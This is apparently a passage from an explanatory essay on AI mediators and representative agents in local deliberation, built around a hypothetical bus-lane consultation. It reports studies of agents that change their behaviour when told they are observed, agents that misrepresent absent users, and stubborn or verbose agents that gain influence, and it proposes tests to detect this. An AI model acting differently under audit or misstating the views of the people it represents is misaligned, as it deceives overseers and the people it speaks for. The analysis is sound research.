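Each statement is one person's first choice, so counting first choices would produce a tie. When the statements are compared in pairs, B beats A two to one because the passenger and the shopkeeper prefer it, and beats C two to one because the driver and the shopkeeper prefer it. B therefore wins, although only the shopkeeper ranked it first.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. If the passenger's order were C, A, B and the shopkeeper's were B, C, A, then A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A. The Schulze method resolves such circles by comparing chains of victories. A chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its weakest victory. One statement ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. With these three residents, every chain in the circle has a strength of two, so another rule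 has to break the tie.

Now suppose three of seven residents vote for the driver's order and two vote for each of the other orders in the circle. A beats B by five to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of five, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of four, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct victory over B has a strength of five and the chain from B through C to A has a strength of four. A therefore wins.

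DeepMind wanted a voting rule under which near-copies of a statement do not split the vote. If the machine drafted two slightly different versions of B, counting only first choices could split B's supporters and let A or C win. The Schulze method avoids this, which is useful when one model writes all sixteen candidate statements. But it always produces a winner or a tie, even if the residents dislike every statement.

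### What the 2024 trials found

Tessler and colleagues ran experiments in 2023 with a total of 5,734 adults in the UK, using divisive questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Only the 200 who took part in a virtual citizens' assembly were a representative sample, though Sharoff describes all the participants that way.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
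| Human mediators | 439, in 75 groups | The machine's statement and one by a group member | Participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
| Main trials | 1,692, in 349 groups | Views before and after; first and revised statements | Agreement rose by about 8 points; 64–68% preferred the revised statement |
| Criticisms withheld | 245, in 50 groups | Revisions made with and without the criticisms | Groups ranked revisions made with them higher |
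| Opinions only | 372, in 75 groups | Views before and after rating one another's opinions | No change in agreement |
| Citizens' assembly | 200, representative of the UK | Views before and after mediation, over three weekly sessions | Agreement rose, as in the main trials |

The human mediators were participants picked at random, given instructions and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The 56 per cent is therefore evidence that people somewhat preferred the machine's statements to those of motivated amateurs, but it is little evidence of how the machine compares with professionals. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority view.

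The agreement score is the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group of five split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. An average rise of eight points therefore equals one person changing sides in every five groups. The effect is modest, but meaningful for an exercise that takes fifteen minutes a question.

Participants in the opinions-only trial read and rated one another's paragraphs but could not reply to them. None of the trials let people talk to each other, so they don't show whether the machine does better than a conversation, which matters to anyone thinking of replacing a meeting with it. Views converged to a similar extent in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that the procedure mattered more than the AI.

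To see whether the machine neglected minorities, the researchers used text analysis to place each opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statement and 36 per cent in the revised one, so the minority's criticism seems to have had an effect. Other systems may not do this, and a council that pastes its comments into an ordinary chatbot should not expect the Habermas Machine's results. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested several language models on summarising 1,000 American opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented the views of people who considered themselves in the minority less well than it represented other people's views.

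In the citizens' assembly, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But the participants had heard no expert evidence, so a change of that size on prisons deserves some caution.

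### Participation, quality and equality

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) sets out where an AI mediator might be useful, but reports no new trial. It starts from what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. Democracies want many people to take part, think the issue through and count equally, but it is hard to have all three. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote without requiring any discussion. An open online forum allows many people to join the discussion, but organised interests can dominate it. A citizens' assembly gives its members time and an equal voice, but leaves out everybody else.

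The machine's clearest potential benefit is wider participation, because a language model can process a thousand opinions, too many for a human mediator. However, the trials used groups of only about five. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues propose a hundred virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and then among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statement it produced at each stage. But an objection held by one person at each table could disappear in the first round, even though a hundred people share it.

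Each resident's ballot counts once, but residents are treated equally only if the model predicts their rankings accurately. The 2026 paper acknowledges that language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. It suggests showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, which would be a sensible condition for any public use.

The machine contributes least to quality. Its designers deliberately left out fact-checking, and it may repeat an error that the participants share. Tessler and colleagues suggest adding balanced briefings, expert evidence or an AI assistant that finds sources. Each addition takes more of the participants' time, which brings back part of the trade-off.

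### Where questions and reasons go

The machine does fairly well on the access test, since a resident can take part from home in fifteen minutes. But some people will stay away because of the AI. Sharoff reports a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If its predictions are about equally accurate for everyone, the machine also protects equal voice better than most meetings do, because nobody can talk over anyone else.

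The machine does badly on openness to question because it redrafts the statement without making people examine disputed claims, as they would in Habermas's discourse. Suppose the passenger writes that the lane would save six minutes, and the driver doubts it. He never sees her paragraph, so he can criticise the figure only if it reaches the group statement. The next draft may then drop the figure, keep it or mention that some residents disagree. Nobody has to show where the figure came from, and the passenger may never learn that anyone questioned it.

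It is harder to judge whether people changed their positions because they were persuaded by reasons. The group statements included other people's reasons, which participants may have found convincing. Yet participants in the opinions-only trial also read one another's reasons, and their views did not converge. The machine may have explained the reasons more clearly, or people may have moved towards a statement because it was presented as their group's opinion. An organiser could test this by telling some residents that the same statement came from another group.

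Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, so the machine passes the sincerity test, but the participants might not. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) gives the example of an expert panel that averages its members' estimates. A member who thinks the others' figures are too low can pull the average up by reporting more than she believes. Participants gain less from exaggerating how strongly they feel when they rank statements, but a resident could still write a more extreme opinion than he holds to influence the drafts. Tessler and colleagues admit that the machine relies on sincere input. People had little reason to misrepresent their views in an experiment, but would have more in a consultation that decides local parking rules.

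Writing in private also protects people from pressure by their neighbours. Participants almost never reported feeling pushed towards a view, though they could only report pressure they noticed.

### Agreement as a product

Palomo Hernández argued in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the machine's designers had misread Habermas by requiring discussions to end in agreement. The machine is designed to produce a statement that the group will endorse. If the residents of Station Road found that they could not reconcile their positions, they would have learned something useful, but their discussion would count as a failure by that standard.

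Palomo Hernández also objects that participants only write and rank, and that the designers and their AI chose the questions, though he concedes that an organiser could let participants choose them. He further argues that the machine follows a utilitarian logic of maximising total preference, but this describes a 2022 predecessor better than the 2024 version, which counts rankings.

Tessler and colleagues do not reply to him by name in their 2026 paper, but they address the point about agreement. They say that common ground can include a clear account of a dispute, in the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They describe the machine's statements as proposals for people to criticise, approve or reject. The machine can therefore express disagreement, but little in its design favours this. It selects the statement it predicts people will rank highest, and a vague sentence about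 a safer street could easily rank above an honest description of a split. Tessler and colleagues themselves warn that seeking endorsement from large groups might lead to short, bland statements.

Henrik Skaug Sætra goes further in *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the website of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, and denies that isolated people who exchange text with a machine are deliberating at all. In his view, friction between people helps them understand one another's values, and the trials did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other. He also fears that people who think an AI's wording is neutral may trust it too much and examine it less critically than they would a person's. He offers no evidence that this happened, but organisers could test for it by telling some residents that a person wrote a statement and others that the machine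 wrote it.

Tessler and colleagues concede that private, anonymous exchange does little to build trust or empathy. They reply that whether a good proposal needs trust or empathy is an empirical question, and that people often speak more frankly when nobody is watching. They also point to the people who are affected by a decision but absent from the meeting. This last point is a good one, but it supports using the machine as a richer kind of opinion survey and does not show that the participants reasoned together.

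### Mediators in live conversation

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from such criticisms that endorsement alone cannot measure the quality of a deliberation. Recent experiments in which people did talk to each other support this conclusion.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three discuss how to divide real donations among charities. In the larger of their two studies, 675 people took part in three five-minute discussions, two with an AI mediator and one without. Participants clearly preferred having a mediator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But the gap between those who wrote most and least hardly changed, and groups did not agree significantly more with a mediator, perhaps because they already agreed closely without one.

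The mediators also changed where the money went. With one version, the share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than in discussions without AI. Parisi and colleagues had not designed the study to test for such shifts, so the exact figure needs confirming. Their plausible explanation is that the mediators kept repeating and formalising participants' proposals, including unusual ones, which made those proposals seem more important. On Station Road, a mediator could make one resident's guess of a ten-minute saving seem more important by including it in every summary.

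Other results are more encouraging. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring task. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. An AI mediator that did not know the answer summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and argued against early favourites. The share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate rose from 32.6 to 56.5 per cent. The rise was the same whether the mediator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately, but only the groups with a shared mediator revealed significantly more of their private facts about that candidate.

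A hiring task with a correct answer is more like estimating how many minutes the lane would save than deciding whom the street is for. For the estimate, one resident may know about school holidays and another about roadworks. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers a promising alternative for disputes like the one over whom the street is for. In the study, 1,173 Americans discussed contested policies in groups of three. Some first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason.

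Those groups then scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the reasons and respect in their discussions than groups that had watched an unrelated video. They also scored higher than groups that had answered similar questions in writing without AI. The benefit came mainly from groups with people on both sides of the issue. A language model did the scoring, though the researchers checked a sample by hand. In this design, people do the questioning and the AI does not help word the conclusion. The design still needs monitoring, because people who used the chatbot tended to change their opinions right after talking to it, before they had heard from anyone else.

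### Dissent, rejected drafts and human mediators

The council should normally publish dissent when it uses an AI mediator, since hiding disagreement fails the test of equal voice. It could publish the final statement with the number of people who endorsed it and a short account, in the dissenters' own words, of what they rejected. In a group of five neighbours, though, everyone may guess who wrote the objection, and privacy was one reason people could be frank. The council could combine the dissent from several groups, leave out names, and ask the writers for permission before quoting them.

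The next decision is who may reject a draft. Since the Schulze method picks a winner even from statements that everybody dislikes, the ballot should include "none of these". Each resident should also be able to refuse to have a statement published in her name. That is better than letting one person block publication, because if one of five residents refused, the other four could still publish the statement as coming from four out of five.

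The council also needs a rule for its own powers. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes processes that only inform an authority, processes whose result takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under a rule fixed in advance, and processes whose result is binding. The paper is about decisions on AI, but the distinction applies equally well to decisions about a street. The council should say which kind of process it is running before participants start writing. For Station Road, a process that only informs the council is enough, because so little is known about how the machine performs when real interests are at stake. The council may then decline to follow a statement, but it should not be able to suppress one or send it back for friendlier wording.

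A person should mediate when the participants will have to rely on each other afterwards, when one side has power over the other, or when someone must establish a disputed fact before the discussion can continue. Nothing in the 2024 trials suggests the machine can replace a trained mediator in such cases. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human mediator could use the machine's statements as drafts and edit them before the group sees them. If the council does this, it should keep both versions so residents can see what the editor changed. The council could use AI drafts for the several hundred people who comment online and hire a mediator for the shopkeepers and wheelchair users who need the same stretch of kerb.

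## Letting AI agents speak for absent people

An AI mediator can process a thousand opinions, but people still have to write them. A hospital porter who works nights may care more about the Station Road bus lane than most residents do, yet never open the consultation page because he is asleep when it is busy. A representative agent, which states and defends the views of one absent person, could take part for him. After talking to him once, it would follow the discussion and argue for what he wants.

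Joseph Low and Oscar Duys have built a public website, Habermolt, where agents do roughly this. Google DeepMind has tested a different version in experiments with simulated and real people.

### How Habermolt works

*Habermolt*, a report the builders wrote with three colleagues, describes the procedure. A new user chats with an agent, which asks about her values and opinions. The agent saves what it judges worth keeping in a memory, a plain text document that it uses for every later topic. The user also sets how often the agent checks the site for new discussions. At each check, the agent joins the discussions that it judges its memory covers well enough. The user does not have to be online or know that the discussion exists.

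When the agent joins, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences from its memory. Its instructions are to begin with a clear claim, follow with the strongest reason and avoid phrases such as "on the other hand". If the memory gives no clear signal on the topic, the agent is supposed to write that it has no clear position. A user who cares about a particular topic can ask for an interview on it first.

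The agents then look for a group statement, much as the Habermas Machine does, but they do both the drafting and the ranking. Any agent may propose a statement after reading all the opinions, every agent ranks the statements on its user's behalf, and the Schulze method determines the winner. Discussions have no rounds, so a new statement can arrive weeks after an agent ranked the others. The site puts it in the middle of that agent's ranking until the agent next checks in, so the porter's ranking could temporarily include a position that neither he nor his agent chose.

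Users can later edit the memory, an opinion, a ranking or a statement their agent proposed, and the site immediately recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows each user the recent action by their agent that another model judged most likely to misrepresent them.

The agents read one another's opinions but do not converse. If a driver wants to know why the porter holds the view under his name, Habermolt gives her no way to ask. It combines opinions without the stage of challenge and reply that Habermas called discourse, so correcting an opinion that misrepresents someone falls mainly to that person.

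### Opinions that sound alike

By May 2026 the site had held 140 deliberations, in which 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions. Nobody knew what the users would have written themselves, which would have been the ideal comparison, so the builders measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were to one another. Software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the lists. A higher score means more similar texts, and identical texts score 1.

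Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all the agents had substantial memories. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. Some users connected their own agents, which presumably ran on a wider range of models. Those agents' opinions scored 0.747, so the similarity is probably not specific to one company's model.

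The comparison is weak evidence because it sets only 33 opinions written after an interview against 766 written from memory, and users who ask for an interview may have more unusual views to begin with. Opinions can also be similar because the users agree. *Habermolt*'s explanation is still plausible: the opinions reflect the model's own tendencies on a topic instead of what the agent knows about its user.

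Suppose the porter's agent interviewed him in spring about hospital parking charges, and he said they were too high. In June he sold his car, and he now takes the first bus home. In autumn the agent, unaware of this, joins the bus-lane discussion and writes that he opposes the lane because hospital staff need to drive. That is a reasonable guess from what he said about parking, and nobody has lied, but the opinion fails the sincerity test because it presents the guess as his view. It also does badly on openness to question, because if someone asks why he puts drivers before bus passengers, he has no reason to give, and any reason the agent supplied would also be a guess.

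Interviewing him about the bus lane would help, but the questions can influence his answer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, an article by Low and Duys, gives the example of a parent whose agent asks about banning social media for children under 15. She leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

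The winning group statements are also vague. The builders compared ten ways of producing a statement from the opinions in ten deliberations, and two language models judged how easily a policymaker could act on the results. A score of 1 meant a bare principle, 2 a general direction and 5 a drafted policy. Habermolt's winning statements averaged 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other, while statements from a single model told to be specific averaged 3.9 and 2.9.

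*Habermolt* concludes that the specific statements were less representative, but the judges disagreed sharply. Each judge compared the specific statement with a plainer one from the point of view of each agent's user. One judge favoured the specific statement for 26 per cent of the agents on which it gave a consistent verdict, and the other did so for 87 per cent. An organiser should not assume from this that people will reject a concrete proposal.

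### Few users correct their agents

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only 8 ever revised one. The agents may have represented most of the others well, but it is at least as likely that most users never checked. Low and Duys report that people do not bother to check their agents when the outcome will not change anything, so residents might be more careful with a decision about their own street.

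Users made few corrections, and about half of those followed an email asking people to review their agents' work. Some users toned down claims that were too strong, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others wanted the agent to mention a second consideration alongside the first. One wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying", and the agent produced a simpler version. The instruction to avoid hedging may have caused some of the overstatement, since it makes mixed feelings hard to report.

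Asking the agent for a new version did not always work. One user objected to an argument for world government by pointing out that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent agreed that it had failed there but still argued for world government, and the user gave up.

If the porter corrects his opinion on the bus lane, the agent will usually update its memory too, which improves what it writes from then on. But opinions it has already posted in similar discussions stay wrong until he finds and edits each one. The edit itself doesn't show whether the agent had misunderstood him or he had changed his mind. An organiser testing whether people change their positions for reasons would need to know which it was, and the builders suggest asking the user.

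An unrevised opinion is therefore poor evidence that the user approves of it. On sincerity, an organiser can say only that the agent posted the opinion and that nobody objected. On openness to question, Habermolt lets users challenge what their agents write, but more than nine in ten have never done so, which leaves other participants with little protection.

The Japanese political party Team Mirai, which won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026, asks for approval earlier. According to *Supercooperation*, a workshop report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, citizens describe a problem to the party's chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a summary. The party receives the summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches her experience. She can do this at the screen, while she still remembers what she said. But the software cannot speak for her on a topic she has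 never heard about, and the ability to do so is much of Habermolt's appeal.

### How agents gain influence over a group

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), five of Google DeepMind's representative agents took turns in a text discussion, and a mediator called the Policy Writer drafted a policy after each round. In most of the experiments, language models with invented life stories also played the people the agents represented.

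In the first experiment, the agents wrote rules for groups of AI agents that work together. All 1,000 discussions ended in agreement at the earliest point allowed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted 90 per cent of the time in their own group's policy and 69 per cent of the time in the policy of a group where nobody had represented them, so the first figure was high largely because the policies were similar. To create real disagreement, Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets, in which more money for one priority means less for another.

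They measured how close the group's final budget came to the one each person wanted. Suppose the agents were dividing a fund for Station Road:

| Priority | The porter wants | The group decides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lane | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| Crossings | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Parking bays | 10% | 25% | 15 |
| Seats at bus stops | 10% | 15% | 5 |

The differences add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the score is 100 minus 20, or 80. The total is halved because every point the group moves from one priority to another is counted twice. Identical budgets score 100, and budgets that fund entirely different priorities score 0. If the porter's agent had persuaded the group to move five points from parking to the bus lane, the score would have risen to 85.

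An agent can score high without having any influence, since the porter may want what everybody wants. The researchers therefore assigned instructions to the agents at random, which let them attribute differences in average scores to the instructions. In 5,947 simulated deliberations, agents told to write longer messages or to be less cooperative had more influence, as did agents that spoke later. Telling agents to be more analytical had no significant effect.

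A second experiment, with 6,000 deliberations and only Google's Gemini models as representatives, confirmed these results. Simulated people scored 75.0 on average with their own group's budget and 68.8 with budgets on the same topic from groups that did not include their agent, so having a representative added about six points. The table shows how much other factors changed the score in that experiment. The first two figures extend the average effect across the full range of the instruction.

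| Difference between agents | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Messages of about 100 words instead of 5 | about +3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | about +3.1 |
| Stating the person's exact percentages instead of giving no numbers | +2.5 |
| Demanding exaggerated percentages instead of giving no numbers | +2.1 |
| Speaking fifth in each round instead of first | about +1.8 |
| The most influential Gemini model instead of the least | +1.3 |
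| More analytical instead of less | no significant change |

Writing at length was thus worth more than half as much as having a representative at all. This is a serious failure of equal voice, because residents who know how to instruct an agent would have more influence than those who do not. Part of the advantage of length may be legitimate, since a longer message has room for more reasons, but refusing to compromise and speaking last add no reasons. Late speakers may benefit because the mediator writes its draft right after they speak.

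More reassuringly, exaggerating did no better than stating the person's true figures, and in the first set of deliberations it did significantly worse. The exaggerating agents had instructions to wait for the first draft and then demand far more than the person wanted, for example 100 per cent for a priority when the person wanted 60 and the draft gave it 40. Residents whose agents give honest numbers would therefore not be at a disadvantage.

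The lack of an effect from analytical style is also reassuring for anyone who shares Iris Young's worry that formal argument favours the educated. Agents at the low end of that scale made simple appeals in everyday words, including appeals to emotion and identity, while those at the high end built step-by-step arguments with evidence. The porter's agent would therefore have lost nothing by plainly describing his journey home. Good reasons may still have mattered, because the researchers varied the style of the arguments and did not test their quality.

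The choice of model mattered more when the representatives ran on models from different companies. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the others, and those on Mistral Large had less. On a public forum, a resident's influence could therefore depend on which company's model she uses.

### Taking part compared with being represented

Anthis and colleagues then ran a trial with 746 Americans. Each tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order and on different topics in AI policy. In the first, direct discussion, the participant argued with four AI agents playing other people. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, based on that interview and four simulated ones.

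Participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at an average of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for representation by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. They also answered questions about fairness, such as whether they had influenced the outcome and whether the process was free of bias. On these questions, direct discussion and representation both scored higher than the single AI, with no statistically significant difference between the two.

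In the researchers' summary, representation recovered 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. The 68 per cent matches the results of a longer satisfaction questionnaire. On the ratings out of ten, representation recovered only a little over half of the gap.

In the trial's direct discussion, each participant talked only with AI agents, so the trial did not compare representation with a meeting of residents. When the researchers asked participants to imagine discussing policy with other people, the participants split evenly on whether they would prefer that to having an agent represent them.

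People preferred to speak for themselves even though they generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction. Some comments suggest that people missed having control. One participant said they "had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Others found it hard to keep up with the AI agents when speaking for themselves, and a representative could help them.

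Participants also liked being represented more, compared with direct discussion, when the researchers happened to give them a less cooperative agent. One participant who liked being represented still felt that their agent "was steamrolled". If residents could choose, many would probably pick a stubborn agent, which they would like more and which would give them more influence. If everyone did this, nobody would have an advantage, and the group would find it harder to agree.

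### What the absent person misses

In *Legitimation Crisis*, Habermas considered what it means to argue on behalf of absent people. He described a social theorist who imagines a debate between the groups concerned to work out which interests their society is suppressing. Such advocacy, he wrote, "can lead only to a hypothetical result". Only a real discourse among the people involved could confirm it directly. Likewise, the porter's agent can estimate what he would accept, but nobody knows whether he would accept it until he has heard the objections.

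One reason is that people partly discover what they want by arguing about it. Habermas thought that even people's interpretations of their own needs should be open to discussion. The porter might want a faster bus until he reads the comment by the eighty-year-old woman who cannot stand at the stop for twenty minutes, and realises that after a night on his feet he would rather have somewhere to sit. If his agent read the comment for him, it could concede her point, but he would not learn anything about her needs or his own.

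Habermas also took the idea of ideal role taking from the American philosopher George Herbert Mead. In ideal role taking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people learn by putting themselves in everyone else's position. A resident who sends an agent gets no practice at this. Low and Duys write that people build civic habits by arguing things through, and worry that these habits could decay if agents do the arguing for them.

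The DeepMind trial did not test how well agents represent absent people. Participants' own preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after agents represented them, a significant but small difference. But the researchers asked for participants' reactions after each round, so participants could follow what their agents and the others were saying, while a porter who is asleep hears none of it. Some of the change may also have had nothing to do with the discussion, because people who divide 100 points twice may not give the same answer both times, and the trial had no group that did this without a discussion in between.

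Someone who has not heard the arguments has not agreed to the outcome. The Cooperative AI Foundation article accepts that learning what a person would prefer is very different from having a mandate to act for them. DeepMind's instructions to its agents handle this well. An agent must attribute views to the person it represents, may not invent any, and may not accept or reject a proposal on the person's behalf. If the discussion disproves the person's reason, the agent may say that the person would probably reconsider, but not that they have. Habermolt's agents have more power because their rankings decide which statement wins.

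Low and Duys answer that the people they want to represent are usually not in the room. Their example is a tenants' committee that decides on a rent increase while most tenants are elsewhere. If those people would otherwise go unheard, even an imperfect agent can raise a reason that nobody present had thought of. Habermas's critics have noted that his own theory also depends on some advocacy of this kind.

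Anthis and colleagues make a similar case and extend it to technical subjects, which most people would need long training to discuss, and to subjects that depend on confidential information, though their trial tested neither. An agent that has studied traffic modelling could help the porter if it explained its reasoning to him afterwards. Confidential subjects are more troubling, because he cannot check the agent's arguments if they rest on information he is not allowed to see.

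The argument from absence is strongest where nobody could realistically have included the person. It is weaker for Station Road, where the council could also hold a meeting at the hospital when the night shift ends. The council might not bother once it can report that 300 hospital workers had agents in the discussion. Some participants at the Seoul workshop described by the Cooperative AI Foundation thought AI could do more for citizens' assemblies by helping members deliberate than by simulating a larger crowd. The council could reasonably use representative agents to find overlooked reasons, but it should not treat them as evidence of how many people support the lane.

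### Rules for representative agents on Station Road

A word limit would remove the largest advantage in the DeepMind results. The council could give each agent the same number of messages, each at most 60 words long. Someone with a complicated situation, such as a wheelchair user who changes buses twice, could attach a longer statement in her own words. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets, which let an agent speak a fixed number of times, whenever it chooses, but nobody has tested whether these make influence more equal.

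The order of speaking should rotate. With five agents and five rounds, each agent could speak once in every position. The last agent to speak before the final draft might still have an advantage, so the council could collect all the messages from the last round before showing them to the mediator in random order. The council should also set how cooperative the agents are and run them all on the same model. Residents would decide what their agents argue for, and the council would make sure that no agent gained from being more stubborn. Using the same model and settings might make the agents sound even more alike, so good interviews would matter more.

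Each agent should interview its resident about each new topic, and stay out of the discussion if it hasn't. A five-minute interview about the bus lane would have revealed that the porter no longer drives. The council should publish the questions and include some that favour each side, so that an agent asks both how long the bus takes and who would lose a parking space. The agent should be free to report that its resident has mixed feelings or no opinion.

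The porter should then approve the opinion before it appears. After that, a weekly email is probably too little. The agent could text him before it changes position, when somebody asks a question it cannot answer from the interview, and shortly before the discussion closes. Each message should include the strongest objection so far, so that he hears at least some of the argument. Besides approving, he could reply "you got me wrong" or "I have changed my mind". If he says the agent got him wrong, it should list its other posts that rely on the same mistake and offer to correct them together. If he never replies, the page should mark anything the agent has added since his approval as unconfirmed.

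Finally, the council should check the agents' accuracy without relying on residents to complain. It could ask a random sample of residents to write a short opinion before seeing what their agents had posted, and then to compare the two. Habermolt has no such comparison, so its builders had to judge their agents by how much the agents sounded alike.

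## Telling argument from strategic talk in an AI agent

Suppose a bus company runs an agent in the Station Road debate, and the page labels it as the company's. The agent writes, "The lane would save six minutes in term time." An agent trying to work out with residents what the street needs could post this sentence, and so could an agent instructed to get the lane built whatever anyone says. The figure is true in both cases, so rereading the post will not show whether the agent is acting communicatively or strategically.

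People usually work out one another's aims by noticing how behaviour changes with circumstances. If a shopkeeper tells his landlord that the lane will ruin him, but tells a man who wants to buy the shop that it will bring in trade, the comparison reveals that he is speaking strategically, though either remark alone would sound sincere. Such comparisons are easier with an AI agent than with a person, because the organisers can run the agent many times and change only the audience it expects, the goal in its instructions, or the arguments people put to it. An agent engaged in communicative action would give every audience the same facts. Its account of the evidence would not reverse whenever its instructions did, and it would drop claims that had been refuted but keep those that people merely disliked.

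### Changing the audience

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) had four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 debate whether artificial intelligence has consciousness, in 100 sessions of ten rounds each. The four copies in a session had the same instructions, which included a notice about who was watching. Only this notice varied between sessions. It had five versions, each used in twenty sessions.

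They measured the variety of the agents' vocabulary by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. "The bus is late and the tram is late" has six different words out of nine, which gives 0.67. For each session they calculated how much this ratio rose from the first round to the last. They also recorded the average message length.

| What the notice told the agents | Rise in vocabulary variety | Average message length |
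|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing, recording and evaluating them | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| The same, without naming the observers | 24.2% | 1,208 characters |
| An automated AI auditor is evaluating them, and no humans are watching | 22.2% | 1,201 characters |
| Nobody is observing them | 20.6% | 1,198 characters |
| University researchers are the intended audience but are not monitoring them | 17.7% | 1,239 characters |

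Covas and Hidalgo Toledo call this pattern "functional strategic action", meaning that an agent fits the form of its messages to the reception it can expect, whether or not it has intentions. The word "functional" lets them use Habermas's term without deciding whether a language model wants anything. This is sensible, since nobody running a forum can decide that either. They then compare the debates with the coffeehouse, which they take as a model of argument among equals, free from surveillance. They write that "the digital coffeehouse, under surveillance, begins to resemble the court". Real coffeehouses had informers, but the claim about the agents does not depend on that history.

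The figures do not support the claim that surveillance turns debate into performance. If it did, watched agents should differ from unwatched ones. Vocabulary rose by 24.9 per cent among agents that researchers were evaluating and by 20.6 per cent among agents told that nobody was observing them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the ten possible pairs of conditions, the only one that differed significantly on vocabulary was evaluation by researchers versus an audience of researchers without monitoring. Twenty sessions per condition are too few to rule out a real difference of four points, so these results do not refute the claim.

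The difference in length is statistically much firmer, but tiny. Messages for the academic audience were about 3 per cent longer than the others, or roughly six words. The agents that wrote them had been told in a notice that nobody was monitoring them, so surveillance cannot explain the extra length.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo infer that human evaluators affect agents more than an AI auditor does, but the sessions with the AI auditor did not differ significantly from any others. Their paper also describes the AI-auditor condition inconsistently, at one point as a reworded version of the unwatched one. They report a successful replication after running the other four conditions twice. In three of the four, the two averages agree to a tenth of a percentage point. Individual sessions varied so much that averages of twenty sessions would normally differ by a point or two, so somebody should examine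 the raw data before relying on this agreement.

Even a large, reliable difference in vocabulary would be weak evidence of strategic action. By Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's own reading, watched and unwatched agents made equally sophisticated arguments and drew on the same theories of mind. The watched agents used more numbered lists and headings, while the unwatched ones wrote in prose. Sincere speakers often make such adjustments too. A doctor explains an operation differently to a child and to a colleague, and means what she says to both. The sociolinguist Allan Bell, whose work the paper draws on, based his theory of style on how speakers adapt to their listeners.

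A stronger study would measure what the agents claim. The Station Road organisers could give an agent the traffic count, which shows a saving of six minutes in term and three in the holidays. They could then have it answer the same question from a resident, a bus company manager, and the engineer who is checking its work. They would record whether each answer includes the holiday figure, names its source, says that drivers will wait longer, and recommends the lane. The people who code the answers should not know which audience each one was written for. It would be fine for the agent to give the engineer a technical answer and the resident a plain one, but not to leave out the holiday figure only for the resident.

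Such a study should also use several models and an ordinary topic. The agents in the experiment were debating machine consciousness, and some of the notices said that observers would evaluate how the agents represented their own nature. This may have made the agents unusually sensitive to the notices. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's practical worry is still reasonable, since an agent may behave better in an audit than outside it. The organisers should compare their test results with a sample of the agent's ordinary posts.

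### Changing the agent's goal

Members of a forum often cannot tell which side of a dispute is right, so they cannot check whether an agent persuades people of the truth. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) suggests testing instead whether a language model can persuade people both for and against the same claim. If it can, its power to persuade does not depend on the claim being true.

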